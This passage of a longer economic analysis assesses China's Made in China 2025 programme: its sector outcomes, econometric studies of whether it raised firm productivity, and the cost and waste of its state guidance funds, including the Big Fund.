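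China met its technical target of trains that run at 350 kilometres an hour, and CRRC is now introducing one designed for 400. But Rhodium left rail out of its main analysis because China had basically achieved self-sufficiency and leadership by 2015. Later progress was mostly in replacing the parts that were still imported. Imports of bogies, the wheeled frames under a carriage, fell from $70 million in 2015 to $1.4 million in 2023.

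### Robots and machine tools

The target was for Chinese companies to hold 70 per cent of the home market for industrial robots. The Commission puts their share at 52 per cent in the first three quarters of 2024, up from 18 per cent in 2015, while the European chamber and Mischer put it at 48 per cent. The more exact figures, 51.6 and 48.4, add up to 100, so one of them may be the foreign share, copied by mistake. Other sources suggest the higher figure is right, since they report that Chinese companies overtook foreign ones around that time. Both figures are far below the target.

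The results look better when measured by the number of robots in use. Chinese factories had 49 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2016 and 470 in 2023, more than any European country. That is a success if the purpose was to modernise Chinese factories, regardless of who built the robots, but the result is weaker if the purpose was to build a robot industry. In 2023, six leading Chinese makers of robots and automated machinery together earned only 15 per cent as much as ABB, one of their main European competitors.

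China also met a target of having one or two of the world's top five robot companies when Midea, a household appliance maker, bought the German company Kuka. Kuka was already one of the biggest, so the purchase changed who owned a leading company without creating a new one.

Machine tools are the computer-controlled lathes, drills and cutters that make parts for other machines. The Commission compares the target of 80 per cent for high-end tools with a result of roughly 33 per cent, but this overstates China's progress because the 33 per cent includes simpler machines, which Chinese companies dominate. Their share of the high-end segment was 16 per cent in 2022, double the 2018 figure. Foreign firms also supplied 90 per cent of China's high-end ball screws, which turn a motor's rotation into precise straight movement.

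### Aircraft, satellites and drones

Aviation did poorly on almost every numerical target in the plan. The C919 was due to reach customers by 2020 but did so in 2023. A larger, wide-body jet was due by 2025 and is still being designed. A Chinese engine for the C919 is still in trials. China wanted 15 per cent of the world helicopter market, but American and European companies hold at least 90 per cent.

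Market share looks like the target closest to being met, at 7 per cent of the home market for large aircraft against a goal of 10. That figure covers only 2024, when COMAC delivered 13 C919s. The Wire China found 14 deliveries in eight years, while Boeing and Airbus delivered close to 1,400 comparable jets to Chinese airlines over a decade, which puts COMAC's share at about 1 per cent. Still, a witness told the Commission that no other company had entered the market for big jets in 80 years, so even a late and inferior airliner is unusual.

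In space, by contrast, China met its engineering goals. It brought back samples from the Moon in 2020 and landed a rover on Mars in 2021, both on schedule. It completed its Beidou navigation network in 2020 and finished its space station two years late. The state could meet these goals by spending money and building things, without having to find customers. Chinese rockets still cost more to launch than SpaceX's.

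Drones, which the plan grouped with aviation, are among the successes in any ranking by leadership, but they barely appear in a ranking by targets because the Green Book covers them so briefly. DJI already had half of the North American drone market before the plan began.

### Semiconductors

It is doubtful that China was aiming to make 50 per cent of the chips it needed in 2020. The fact that it made only 16.6 per cent is the most widely quoted failure of Made in China 2025, but analysts worked out the 50 per cent from the Green Book's baseline projection of the industry's output and the size of the market. The Commission acknowledges this in a footnote but still calls the figures goals. Rhodium says there was no explicit self-sufficiency target.

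The projections were also unrealistic because, according to the semiconductor analysts Dan Kim and John VerWey, they assumed the Chinese industry was more competitive than it was. The industry's failure to meet them is better evidence of poor forecasting than of a failed policy.

China was still weak in chips. Local suppliers met about 16 per cent of demand for chipmaking equipment in late 2024. Chinese factories cannot make the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells these machines. Half of the foreign chip companies that Rhodium surveyed expected Chinese competitors to need more than ten years to catch up.

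China made a good deal of progress despite the poor headline result. Its share of world production capacity for older types of logic chip, which go into cars and household goods, rose from 19 per cent in 2015 to 33 per cent in 2023. SMIC, its largest contract manufacturer, became the third biggest in the world by revenue in early 2024. SMIC has also made 7-nanometre chips, though at a high cost. The most advanced chips in commercial production in 2015 were 14-nanometre, so Chinese engineers have passed the frontier as it stood when the plan began, but their competitors had moved further ahead by then. This would be a success if the target were to make a particular product, but a failure if it were to lead the industry.

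Even the 16.6 per cent figure depends on whether it counts chips that foreign companies make in China. South Korean firms own around 62 per cent of China's memory chip production, and Samsung's plant in Xi'an is the largest of its kind in the world. Those factories reduced China's imports but not its dependence on foreign companies.

### Medicine, materials and farm machinery

In medicine, China did well with drugs and badly with equipment. It aimed to win approval abroad for 5 to 10 new drugs by 2025, and American regulators have approved 7 since 2019. Chinese hospitals were supposed to buy 70 per cent of their high-value devices from local suppliers, but in 2024 they bought 26 per cent of their imaging machines locally.

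The new materials category is too broad to assess as a whole, since it runs from petrochemicals to laboratory-made nanomaterials. Carbon fibre is one measurable part. Chinese producers' share of the home market rose from 12.5 per cent in 2015 to over 60 per cent in 2023, largely because wind turbine makers needed the fibre for their blades.

Domestic manufacturers held 90 per cent of the farm machinery market in both 2016 and 2023, against a target of 95 per cent. Foreign brands still sell about 80 per cent of high-end machines, such as very powerful tractors.

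### Which successes were pioneering

Several of the successes began as catching up. In the 2000s foreign train makers, including Siemens, Alstom and Kawasaki, had to share their technology with Chinese partners to sell in China. Shipyards in South Korea and elsewhere had already built most of the vessels China wanted to make. Solar power was only partly a case of catching up. Researchers abroad had developed the cells, and Chinese companies found a much cheaper way to manufacture them. Solar panels were already known to work, but it was uncertain how cheap they could become.

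Electric cars come closest to pioneering, since planners hedged between batteries and fuel cells. China also achieved smaller firsts. The private company LandSpace launched a methane-burning rocket before two American competitors did, and in 2023 China brought the world's first fourth-generation nuclear reactor online. Drones were also new, although the plan contributed little to them.

The clearest failures were mostly in fields where China was trying to catch up. Chinese engineers could not match foreign firms in advanced chips, airliners or high-end machine tools. This counts against Naughton's premise about having nobody to copy. A leading firm gives latecomers an example to follow, but it also keeps its know-how secret and already has the customers. Rhodium found that Chinese firms made their greatest gains under three conditions: heavy capital needs, a large home market and no established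 global leader. Perez and Soete had predicted in 1988 that the lack of an established leader would help latecomers.

The pattern does not refute Naughton, because a scorecard can easily miss failed attempts at new technology. A technology that never works has no market share, and planners may quietly drop the target. Results were somewhat worse where the goals depended on new science. New materials had the lowest completion rate in the South China Morning Post's count, at 75 per cent. The unmet goals included certain superconductors and a graphene electrode that was supposed to double the range of electric cars. But 75 per cent is still a respectable rate, and many of the other materials were not new, so this is only weak evidence that China was better at industries without a leader than at technologies without a proven design.

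### What a market share leaves out

None of these results shows what would have happened without the plan, whether China could have used the money better, or who earned a profit. Companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong took only 6 per cent of global profits in high-tech industries, according to research on large listed companies in 2022 that Rhodium cites, far less than their share of production would suggest. Foreign companies still account for 28 per cent of China's exports, so they are partly responsible for a rise in exports.

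Some of the evidence is disappearing. China has tightened its laws on espionage and state secrets, fewer consultants now study its technology from inside the country, and the government never published its science plan for the years up to 2035. Outsiders may therefore believe in a breakthrough that has not happened or miss a real one, as many did with the 7-nanometre chip in the phone Huawei released in 2023.

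Most outside reviewers also still judge sectors against the targets set in 2015. The US Chamber of Commerce translated the Green Book late that year, and several later assessments were based on its translation, according to the Chamber's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy*. Chinese advisers updated the roadmap in 2017, 2019 and 2023, so a sector that missed its target set in 2015 may have been working towards a different one.

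Market shares are also a better measure of the plan's later aim, self-reliance, than of its original aim. Mischer says the plan was first meant to keep China out of the middle-income trap, in which a country's growth stalls before it becomes rich. Market shares are a poor measure of whether Chinese households are on course to become richer.

Grading the sectors one at a time also leaves out the spillovers between them, which Naughton's economic case depends on. The Commission believes these spillovers may be the plan's most lasting result, but it gives examples without measuring the effect.

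## How much of the result the programme caused

Larger Chinese manufacturers spent 0.97 per cent of their revenue on research and development in 2015 and 1.54 per cent in 2020. Their inflation-adjusted sales per worker grew by 2.6 per cent a year from 2016 to 2020, about 8 percentage points slower than in the previous five years. Zhang (2021) calculated these figures from official statistics in *中国の産業補助金と上場企業のイノベーション活動*, a study of Chinese subsidies written for a Japanese government research institute. Anyone who judged Made in China 2025 by comparing the years before and after its launch would have to attribute both the extra research spending and the slower growth to the programme.

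Much else changed in China after 2015, so neither conclusion would be safe. Measuring how much of the result the plan caused means estimating what Chinese firms would have done if the State Council had never published it.

It is especially hard to tell how much of a result a programme caused when the government backs industries that are already growing. *PRC Industrial Policies Postdate Rather Than Lead Economic Activity* (Holz, 2020) compares investment in more than 560 narrowly defined industries. From 2012 to 2015, mostly before Made in China 2025 existed, investment in the industries the plan would favour grew 32 percentage points more than in other industries with similar profits, sales growth, ownership and use of capital. From 2015 to 2017, investment in the favoured industries grew about 13 points less.

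The later figure is weak evidence that the plan failed to raise investment. Official statistics have no separate category for electric cars, and the slowdown is no longer statistically significant when Holz accounts for five other industrial policies at the same time. The earlier figure suggests that officials mostly chose industries that companies were already expanding. A simple comparison would attribute that existing expansion to the plan.

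### Difference-in-differences

Most economists who have studied the programme use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that a programme supports some firms and not others, and that the average firm in each group files this many patents a year:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted firms | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Other firms | 6 | 9 | 3 |

After the programme, targeted firms file 7 more patents than the others, but they were already 4 ahead. They file 6 more than they used to, but the other firms also improved by 3 without the programme. The method subtracts one change from the other:

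(16 − 10) − (9 − 6) = 3

This answer is right only if targeted firms would also have gained 3 patents without any help. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can test it directly, but researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. Suppose that in the previous period targeted firms had gone from 5 patents to 10, and the others from 3 to 6. The targeted firms were already gaining 2 more patents per period than the others. If that trend had continued, they would have reached 15 without the programme, so the programme added 1 patent, not 3.

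### Companies that named the programme

Branstetter and Li (2022) applied this method to companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*. They first had to identify the companies the programme had targeted, because the government never published a list. Of the 285,977 subsidies that listed companies had described in any detail by the end of 2018, only 109 referred to the programme.

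They therefore searched manufacturers' annual reports from 2015 to 2018 and counted a manufacturer as targeted if its reports mentioned Made in China 2025. They read the mentions and found that the companies expected to benefit. After dropping companies with unsuitable data, they compared 718 targeted manufacturers with 939 others from 2011 to 2018.

Targeted companies received about 20 per cent more in innovation subsidies than they would have if they had followed the same path as other companies. Their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 0.45 percentage points of sales, a substantial increase compared with an average of 3.9 per cent. (The abstract lists R&D expenditure among the outcomes that did not clearly rise, but the tables and conclusion show that it rose relative to sales.) The companies showed no clear gain in Chinese or American patents, sales per worker or profit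 margins.

There was also no clear gain in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The estimate was an increase of 1 per cent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 2 per cent to a rise of about 5 per cent. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a worthwhile gain of 3 or 4 per cent is still possible.

The check on earlier years also failed for Chinese patents, because targeted companies were already gaining on the others before they first mentioned the programme. One likely reason is that officials considered patents when choosing which companies to support. In its 2016 guidelines, the industry ministry asked applicants for information about their intellectual property. A head start like this normally makes a programme look more effective than it was, so it does not explain why Branstetter and Li found so little effect.

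The results held when the researchers extended the data to 2021, and were broadly similar when they counted every company in the ten sectors as targeted. The journal *Research Policy* published a revised version in 2024. According to *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, this version added European patents and a narrower group of companies that had also disclosed government money connected to the programme, and its conclusions did not change.

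Targeted companies received more innovation subsidies but no more subsidies in total, which makes the other results less surprising. Officials may have given these companies a different mix of support. If both groups received similar amounts of public money, the study provides little evidence about what would happen to companies that received none. According to Zhang, 97 per cent of listed manufacturers received at least one subsidy in 2019.

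*Picking winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2023) examines whether Chinese subsidies of all kinds make listed companies more productive. From 2007 to 2018, less productive companies tended to receive more, and the subsidies then appeared to slow their productivity growth. Branstetter and colleagues found no productivity benefit even from subsidies meant for research or better equipment, although subsidised companies employed slightly more people.

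This is strong evidence that Chinese officials do not consistently pick winners. It is weaker evidence that subsidies do harm, because officials may subsidise a struggling company to protect its workers, and its productivity might have suffered even without the subsidy. The companies in Made in China 2025, by contrast, were already more productive than others before the programme began.

### Companies that received its subsidies

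Zhang's results are more favourable. Zhang searched the names and stated purposes of about 250,000 subsidies to listed manufacturers for words connected with the ten sectors, such as "robot", "5G", "tractor" and "vaccine", and counted a company as targeted if it had received at least one matching subsidy. Zhang then looked for other companies with similar research, patents, size, productivity, profits and ownership in 2012 to 2014. This left 275 targeted companies and 1,296 others, with data from 2007 to 2019.

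After 2015 the targeted companies spent 14.9 per cent more on research and development than the comparison implied. They also invested 29.2 per cent more in plant, equipment and intangible assets, and sold 23.4 per cent more. The abstract reports 18.3 per cent more patent applications, but in the tables that figure is for patents granted, including minor types such as designs. Applications rose by 13.3 per cent across all types and by 17.3 per cent for invention patents, the only Chinese type that examiners check for novelty. Productivity did not clearly improve.

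Defining targeted companies by the subsidies they receive introduces a bias. A company about to start a large project has more reason to apply for a grant, and the project may bring research, factories, sales and patents even if the application fails. Matching companies on their past does not remove this bias, because two companies with the same history can have different plans.

Zhang tried to rule out such hidden causes by assigning an invented programme to 275 randomly chosen companies, with a random starting year, 500 times. On average, the invented programmes had no effect. This makes it unlikely that the real result was due to chance, but it does not test for selection, because companies chosen at random have not applied for anything.

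### Why the findings differ

The two definitions of a targeted company probably explain much of the disagreement. A company can easily mention a national plan in its annual report, and 43 per cent of the companies in Branstetter and Li's comparison did. Some may have received little help, which would make the programme's effect look smaller than it was. Only 18 per cent of Zhang's companies counted as targeted. All of these had received money, but they may also have been the ones with the best projects.

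The studies also counted patents differently. Branstetter and Li's main estimate includes the many companies that had no patents. Using a method that leaves these companies out, they found that Chinese invention patents rose by about 26 per cent, more than in Zhang's study. The earlier upward trend may account for some of that gain. The margins of error in the main estimates also overlap, so an increase of around 10 per cent would be consistent with both.

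Even then, a company that knows officials look at its patents has a reason to file more patents without inventing more. Zhang counted patents without measuring their quality. Branstetter and Li's estimate for American patents, which are harder to get, was only 3 per cent and was not statistically significant by their usual standard.

The studies agree less about research than they appear to. Branstetter and Li measured research spending as a share of sales, while Zhang measured the amount spent. Sales at Zhang's companies grew faster than research spending, so research must have fallen slightly as a share of sales, which is the opposite of what Branstetter and Li found. The programme probably did lead targeted companies to do more research, but it is unclear whether they became more research-intensive or just bigger.

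The studies' findings on productivity are consistent, although their methods differ. This matters most for Naughton's argument because he sees growth as the purpose of industrial policy. A research subsidy achieves its immediate purpose if companies do more research, but the country becomes richer only if that research leads to better products or lower costs.

Some other studies are more positive. Xu, in *Towards Green Innovation by China's Industrial Policy*, used data on listed manufacturers from 2010 to 2020 and found that the programme increased environmental innovation. But there is little research for a policy of this size, and Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, describe the systematic study of Chinese industrial policy as still in its infancy.

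### Where support worked better

Individual companies can differ greatly from the average. In *When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small technology companies on an exchange that China set up for young firms. They measured how well each company's mix of capital and labour suited the place where it operated. For example, a company that uses a lot of machinery should do better in a city where capital is plentiful and therefore cheap.

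Without the programme, a company one standard deviation better suited to its surroundings than the average filed about 9 per cent more patent applications. In the targeted industries, this advantage almost disappeared after 2015. Small companies in these industries took on more bank loans but did not receive significantly more in subsidies.

Hua and colleagues conclude that the programme overrode market signals. That is plausible, but well-suited companies could have lost their advantage either because they did worse or because badly suited ones did better, and only the first would clearly be a loss. In the full article, *Industrial policy, congruence, and innovation*, they call the programme a "double-edged sword" because loans helped companies innovate in unfavourable places but also left them with more debt. The effect was concentrated in 2015 and 2016 and no longer significant from 2017,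 which looks more like a burst of lending after the announcement than a lasting change in what the companies could do.

A study of earlier policies is harder to reconcile with Naughton's premise about having nobody to copy. In *Industrial policy intensity, technological change, and productivity growth*, Mao, Tang and colleagues (2021) collected 6,533 Chinese policy documents from 2000 to 2012 and counted how often they targeted each of 72 industries. Documents from the highest authorities counted three times as much as those from ordinary ministries. The researchers compared these counts with the productivity of companies in a national tax survey from 2005 to 2012.

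Policy did more for productivity in industries that were new everywhere, such as biotechnology and mobile communications, than in those where China was catching up, such as machine tools. Mao and colleagues attribute this difference to established foreign companies, which teach Chinese suppliers the simple tasks but keep the valuable know-how to themselves. In a new industry, no foreign company has that advantage yet.

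This fits the better results that Rhodium Group found in industries without an established leader. But China's planners did have somebody to copy when they chose emerging industries, because they largely followed lists that richer countries had drawn up. The number of documents is also a crude measure of support, since it was almost unrelated to how much subsidy companies received. The study gives good reason to doubt that governments can only help with catching up, but it does not show that they can choose between untested technologies.

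### What listed companies leave out

Much of the discouraging evidence comes from listed companies, which accounted for only 25 per cent of sales and 30 per cent of research spending among larger Chinese manufacturers in 2019. Huawei and DJI have never listed their shares, and several of the new electric car makers listed theirs in New York. If the programme mainly helped new companies enter an industry, studies of established ones could easily miss that effect. Listed companies are still a sensible place to look for the effects of subsidies, since Zhang estimates that they received about 55 per cent of all subsidies to manufacturers in 2013.

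Difference-in-differences also assumes that the programme did not affect the comparison group, which is false if there are spillovers. In the invented example, the other firms might have learned from the targeted ones and filed 1 extra patent each as a result. They would then have gained only 2 without the programme, so the programme would have given targeted firms 4 extra patents each. The method would still give 3, and it would leave out the benefit to the other firms. If targeted firms instead took customers or engineers from the others, the method would overstate the programme's benefit.

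Comparing whole industries deals with part of this, because it captures help that reaches every company in a sector, such as government purchasing or barriers to imports. Branstetter and Li made this comparison and still found no clear gain in productivity. But a better battery can also help companies outside the battery industry, and no study of the programme has yet added up such benefits across the economy.

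Measuring productivity by sales may also miss some progress. Branstetter and Li adjusted for average prices in each industry but did not have prices for individual companies. A car maker that builds a much better car but has to sell it cheaply in a price war can look no more productive than before.

All these studies of Made in China 2025 measure what it added to existing policies, which is probably their most important limitation. China had been funding research on electric cars since 2001, so a comparison that begins a few years before 2015 includes much of that support in the baseline. The programme could have added little even if two decades of industrial policy had achieved a great deal. For the same reason, the success of electric cars is poor evidence that this plan worked.

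### Infrastructure and industrial know-how

If the programme added little, something else must explain why Chinese manufacturers became so strong. *The Real China Model*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay by Dan Wang and Arthur Kroeber, argued that China's deeper strength lies in its infrastructure and the practical knowledge of its industrial workforce. Good transport and plentiful electricity help every factory, and engineers can apply much of what they learn from making one product to the next.

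The evidence from companies fits this explanation quite well. Targeted companies use the same ports and power lines as other companies and hire from the same pool of engineers, so a difference-in-differences comparison would cancel out these advantages and show little difference between the two groups. Holz found that investment also grew unusually fast in a range of light industries that planners had mostly ignored, including furniture. The explanation supports Naughton's view that such general advantages did more for China's growth than any targeting of sectors.

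Infrastructure alone cannot explain why Chinese companies did well in batteries and badly in airliners, since both industries use the same grid. Know-how can explain more of the difference but is harder to separate from industrial policy. Mao and colleagues point out that China had no wind turbine industry before 1994 and built one after a series of government initiatives between 1997 and 2007. By the time Made in China 2025 began, that industry's skills looked like an existing strength. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) similarly describes state-backed facilities that help companies move quickly from research to large-scale production.

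The explanation is therefore a more convincing argument against crediting the 2015 plan than against industrial policy in general. Some of the know-how came from ordinary commercial experience and foreign companies, but some came from factories that earlier subsidies had helped to build. Nobody has yet measured how much came from each.

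## What the programme cost and why money was wasted

Since 2014 Chinese governments have paid for many new factories through guidance funds, which officials hoped would spend public money with the discipline of venture capital. At the end of 2014 these funds had a combined size of only a couple of hundred billion yuan. By 30 June 2020 the funds with a stated size added up to 11.27 trillion yuan (about $1.6 trillion), according to Naughton. Local governments controlled more than three-quarters of that total.

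That total is what the founders hoped to raise. DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy (2022), in *Red Ink*, found that the funds had raised 5.65 trillion yuan by the end of 2020, about half of what they had announced. One national fund for the Strategic Emerging Industries announced 300 billion yuan and raised 30 billion in its first round. Three state banks also promised that fund at least 2.5 trillion yuan in loans and capital over five years, so the money raised was not the whole commitment.

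### Following the money through one fund

A ministry or city government starts a guidance fund and appoints a company to manage it. The company chooses the investments, as a venture capital firm would, and keeps part of any return above a target. Other investors join as limited partners, who put in money and can lose it but do not run the fund. The rules forbid the founding agency from interfering in the fund's daily business.

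The best-known guidance fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which two ministries founded in September 2014 to build up the chip industry. The finance ministry put in 36 billion yuan, the investment arm of the state-owned China Development Bank 22 billion, and the state tobacco monopoly 11 billion. Companies owned by the cities of Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan also invested. A sale of preferred shares, which pay a fixed return, brought the first round to 138.7 billion yuan. A former vice president of China Development Bank headed the management company. People in the industry told Naughton that the founders wanted a financier rather than an engineer, to signal that they were serious about earning a return.

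The fund's managers were aiming for a return of only 5 per cent, but even that proved too high, so they had to set up a separate "strategic" part of the fund with a target return of zero.

One of the Big Fund's early investments was in the chipmaker SMIC, which used the money to expand. The fund also held part of SMNC, the SMIC subsidiary that runs its plants in Beijing. In June 2026 SMIC bought the 49 per cent of SMNC it didn't own from five shareholders, including the Big Fund, in exchange for new SMIC shares worth 40.6 billion yuan, as Cao (2026) reports in *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*.

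The fund therefore exchanged a stake that was hard to sell for publicly traded shares, and received no cash. Whether the state makes a profit depends on what the fund originally paid and what it eventually gets for the shares. Even a profit could overstate the return to the state, because part of SMIC's value comes from other state support that taxpayers also paid for.

### Four reasons the money went astray

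Naughton finds four connected problems in the design of these funds. The most basic is that nearly all the money comes from the state. The finance ministry's 36 billion yuan attracted almost three times as much from other investors, but they were all state-owned, so in his words it was "all government money". Private companies have little reason to hand their money to a fund's managers, because they can invest in chips directly and then bring in a guidance fund as a partner, which the rules encourage. The state thus lost a useful check, because private investors would have asked harder questions about where their own money was going.

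Most of the money still comes from the state. Government funds supply more than 80 per cent of the money in China's market for unlisted investments, according to Yue's *Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits* (2025). In July 2026 the state insurer China Life agreed to provide 4.999 billion yuan of a new 5-billion-yuan chip fund, according to Li's *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (2026). A smaller chip fund from June 2026 is a partial exception. An affiliate of the private internet company Alibaba took 10.2 per cent of it and the equipment maker AMEC took 7.7 per cent, according to Anadolu Agency's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*. AMEC, however, had received money from the Big Fund.

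Investors also expect the state to cover losses. The regulations behind the Big Fund let the finance ministry set money aside to pay the preferred shareholders if profits fell short. Officially the state promises nothing more, but Naughton doubts that anyone believes this, because the government pressed rich state companies into joining and would find it awkward to let them lose heavily. He compares the arrangement to Japan's "convoy system" of the 1990s, in which big companies supported one another and the economy took about a decade to recover from the bad investments.

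Managers have little reason to close a failing project either. The planning agency's model rules list three grounds for rewarding them: the total value of the assets they manage, past returns, and obedience to industrial policy. Writing off a bad investment immediately reduces the total value of those assets.

Chinese officials also complain that managers take too few risks. CSET's *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council*, a translation of rules from January 2025, lists this among the problems the rules address, along with bureaucrats who meddle in investment decisions. A fund can waste money even if it does little pioneering work, because a manager who expects blame for losing state money will prefer established companies, and will then keep them going to avoid admitting a loss. Within about a year, the Big Fund had bought into the largest Chinese company at each of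 four stages of chip production: design, manufacturing, packaging and equipment.

The third problem is what Naughton calls "soft corruption". Venture capitalists expect most start-ups to fail, so a fund manager can give money to a friend whose company was never meant to succeed, and the failure will look normal. He says many people in Chinese cities know of businesses that claim to work on AI but actually speculate in property. Insiders can also profit when a fund buys shares in listed companies, because they can buy shares before the fund does. The Big Fund made 15 such purchases in the last months of its first round. Naughton describes the temptation convincingly, but he has only anecdotal evidence of how many people gave in to it.

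Finally, regions copy one another. The central government names the priority industries, and cities all over the country set up funds for them, although only a few places have the expertise. The Big Fund was meant to concentrate investment, because small chip plants lose money, but local officials soon dispersed it again. Wuhan started a chip fund of 30 billion yuan, and Nanjing and one of its districts had 60 billion between them. This is reasonable for a mayor, since a new plant brings jobs and tax revenue to the city, while much of the damage from excess capacity falls on factories elsewhere.

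Chinese leaders have recognised most of this. The 25 measures in the 2025 rules aim to stop funds from duplicating one another and crowding out private money, according to Xinhua's *China to promote high-quality development of government investment funds* (2025). The rules also forbid local governments to create funds purely to attract businesses, as KrASIA's *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?* explains. Such rules are hard to enforce because a mayor can always claim that a fund has another purpose.

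### The Big Fund's scandals and later rounds

One of the Big Fund's first deals helped the conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup buy Spreadtrum and RDA, which Naughton calls the two best private Chinese designers of communications chips. Unigroup merged the two companies despite their very different cultures, and both founders eventually left. Unigroup later defaulted on its debts and was restructured (The Bamboo Works, *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*).

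In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency began investigating the fund's chief, Ding Wenwu, and six more senior figures connected with the fund later came under investigation, according to TechNode's *Zhang Xin to head up China's semiconductor Big Fund* (2023). Authorities also investigated Zhao Weiguo, Unigroup's former chairman. In May 2025 a court convicted him of corruption and embezzlement and sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve, Caixin reported in *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025). The sentence becomes life in prison if he commits no further crimes in that time. The court also fined him 12 million yuan for illegally earning profits for family and friends and for harming a listed company, according to Hands Off Cain's *China* (2025).

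These are cases of ordinary corruption. They are evidence of poor supervision, but not of the fake start-ups that worried Naughton. A fine of 12 million yuan does not measure how much the fund lost.

The state did not cut its spending on chips after the scandal. The fund's second round, in 2019, had raised 204 billion yuan, and the third, in May 2024, raised 344 billion, slightly more than the first two together. These figures come from China Policy's *The Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, which also describes how the fund began selling some of its older stakes in 2026. China Policy interprets the sales as a message that a decade of subsidies is ending and companies must now manage without them. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the third round. More probably, the state is moving money from established parts of the industry to those where China is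 weakest, such as materials and equipment.

A well-run fund would do the same, so the sales are mildly encouraging, but they are small. The fund planned to sell up to 2 percentage points of its 5.73 per cent stake in Anlogic, a chip company that was losing between 230 and 280 million yuan in 2025 while its revenue fell by 15 to 22 per cent. Selling a few shares in such a company is easy. When one of these companies runs out of money, officials' response will show whether the guarantee still exists.

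### What the totals count

Guidance funds are only part of the cost. DiPippo and colleagues estimated that China's total spending on industrial policy was at least 1.73 per cent of GDP in 2019, or $248 billion. That is slightly more than the usual outside estimate of China's military spending. The same method gives 0.39 per cent of GDP for the United States and 0.67 per cent for South Korea, the next highest of the eight economies in the study, as The Wall Street Journal (2022) reported.

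Three years later, economists at the International Monetary Fund put the cost much higher, at about 4 per cent of GDP a year (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025, *Industrial Policy in China*). The two estimates differ mainly in what they include.

| | DiPippo and colleagues | Garcia-Macia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total | At least 1.73% of GDP in 2019 | About 4% of GDP a year |
| Subsidies and tax breaks | State-owned firms and listed private firms | State-owned and private firms in favoured sectors |
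| Cheap credit | The borrowing advantage of state-owned firms in any sector | Subsidised credit for favoured sectors |
| Cheap land | Included | Included |
| Guidance funds | 10% of the money invested | Not among the items counted |
| Lost productivity | Not estimated | About 1.2% |

DiPippo and colleagues meant their figure as a minimum. They left out most subsidies to unlisted private companies because the Chinese government does not publish the data. Their largest item, cheap credit, is also only a rough proxy. State-owned companies pay about half a percentage point less on bank loans than private ones, whether they run hotels or make chips. Kennedy later changed some of the assumptions and told The Wire China that the true figure could be about 4.9 per cent of GDP, or $700 billion. The International Monetary Fund's estimate is therefore broadly consistent with the earlier work, and something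 near 4 per cent is a better guess than 1.7.

The estimated cost of guidance funds depends heavily on how cost is defined. DiPippo and colleagues assume that a fund overpays for its shares by 10 per cent, and count only that part as subsidy. If a fund invests 100 million yuan, they record a cost of 10 million. But the state could lose the full 100 million if the company collapses, or make a profit if its shares triple. The 10 per cent is a reasonable guess at the subsidy at the time of the investment, but it doesn't measure the investment's final cost.

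All these figures cover industrial policy as a whole, and nobody has separated out the share that belongs to Made in China 2025.

### Why spending and waste are different

A subsidy moves money from taxpayers to a company, so the amount spent is not itself a loss to the country. The country becomes poorer if the subsidy draws workers and machines away from better uses. Suppose a machine would add 100 yuan of output in a furniture factory and 80 in a robot factory. A subsidy of 30 yuan raises the return in the robot factory to 110 yuan, which makes it more profitable to use the machine there. The government then spends 30 yuan, and the country loses 20 yuan of output.

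Economists call this loss misallocation, and Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate it for the whole economy with a model of how policy affects companies' use of labour and capital. They conclude that it lowers total factor productivity by about 1.2 per cent. If output is

Y = A × F(K, L)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity, then a fall of 1.2 per cent in A means 1.2 per cent less output from the same workers and machines. This loss recurs every year until the misallocation ends. It would be wrong to add it to the 4 per cent and call the sum waste, because most of the 4 per cent is still in somebody's hands in China.

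The estimated cost is large, but it explains little of China's weak productivity growth. If the misallocation had built up evenly over ten years, it would have reduced growth by only about 0.12 percentage points a year. Either something else caused most of the slowdown, or the model leaves out much of the damage. It probably leaves out some benefits too, because a measure of misallocation compares how much firms produce given the knowledge they already have. It does not count what a robot maker learns and later passes on to others. The studies of individual companies would pick up at least the learning inside a firm, but they found no clear gain in productivity.

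### Overcapacity and price wars

The same economists found that subsidies lead companies to produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers lead them to produce too little. In industries with many entrants, the effect of subsidies seems to have been stronger. The Council on Geostrategy's *Chinese industrial policy, trade and the global order* (2025) describes companies that make more than Chinese customers will buy and depend on exports to keep growing, a pattern that has led several middle-income countries to protect their own industries. In May 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said China's dominance in trade was still accelerating.

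Ordinary competition should correct this. Suppose a car costs 100,000 yuan to make, including a share of the factory's cost, and too many factories push the price down to 85,000. Owners will keep running their existing plants if the price covers wages and parts, but they will not build new ones, and capacity will shrink as old plants wear out. Now suppose local governments contribute 15,000 yuan per car. An owner then breaks even at 85,000 yuan and has no reason to leave the market. If each city protects its own factory, the companies keep cutting prices and no factory closes. This would help explain why most Chinese electric car companies lose money.

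Overcapacity is not universal, however. In 2020 Naughton expected it to become a problem in semiconductors, where spending was rising fastest. Six years later a consultant told Cao that SMIC had bought out its Beijing subsidiary because SMIC was short of production capacity, although the purchase gives it a larger claim on existing plants without adding any. SMIC's shortage and Anlogic's falling sales in the same industry suggest that the choice of companies to fund was as much of a problem as the amount of money.

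### What could make the waste worthwhile

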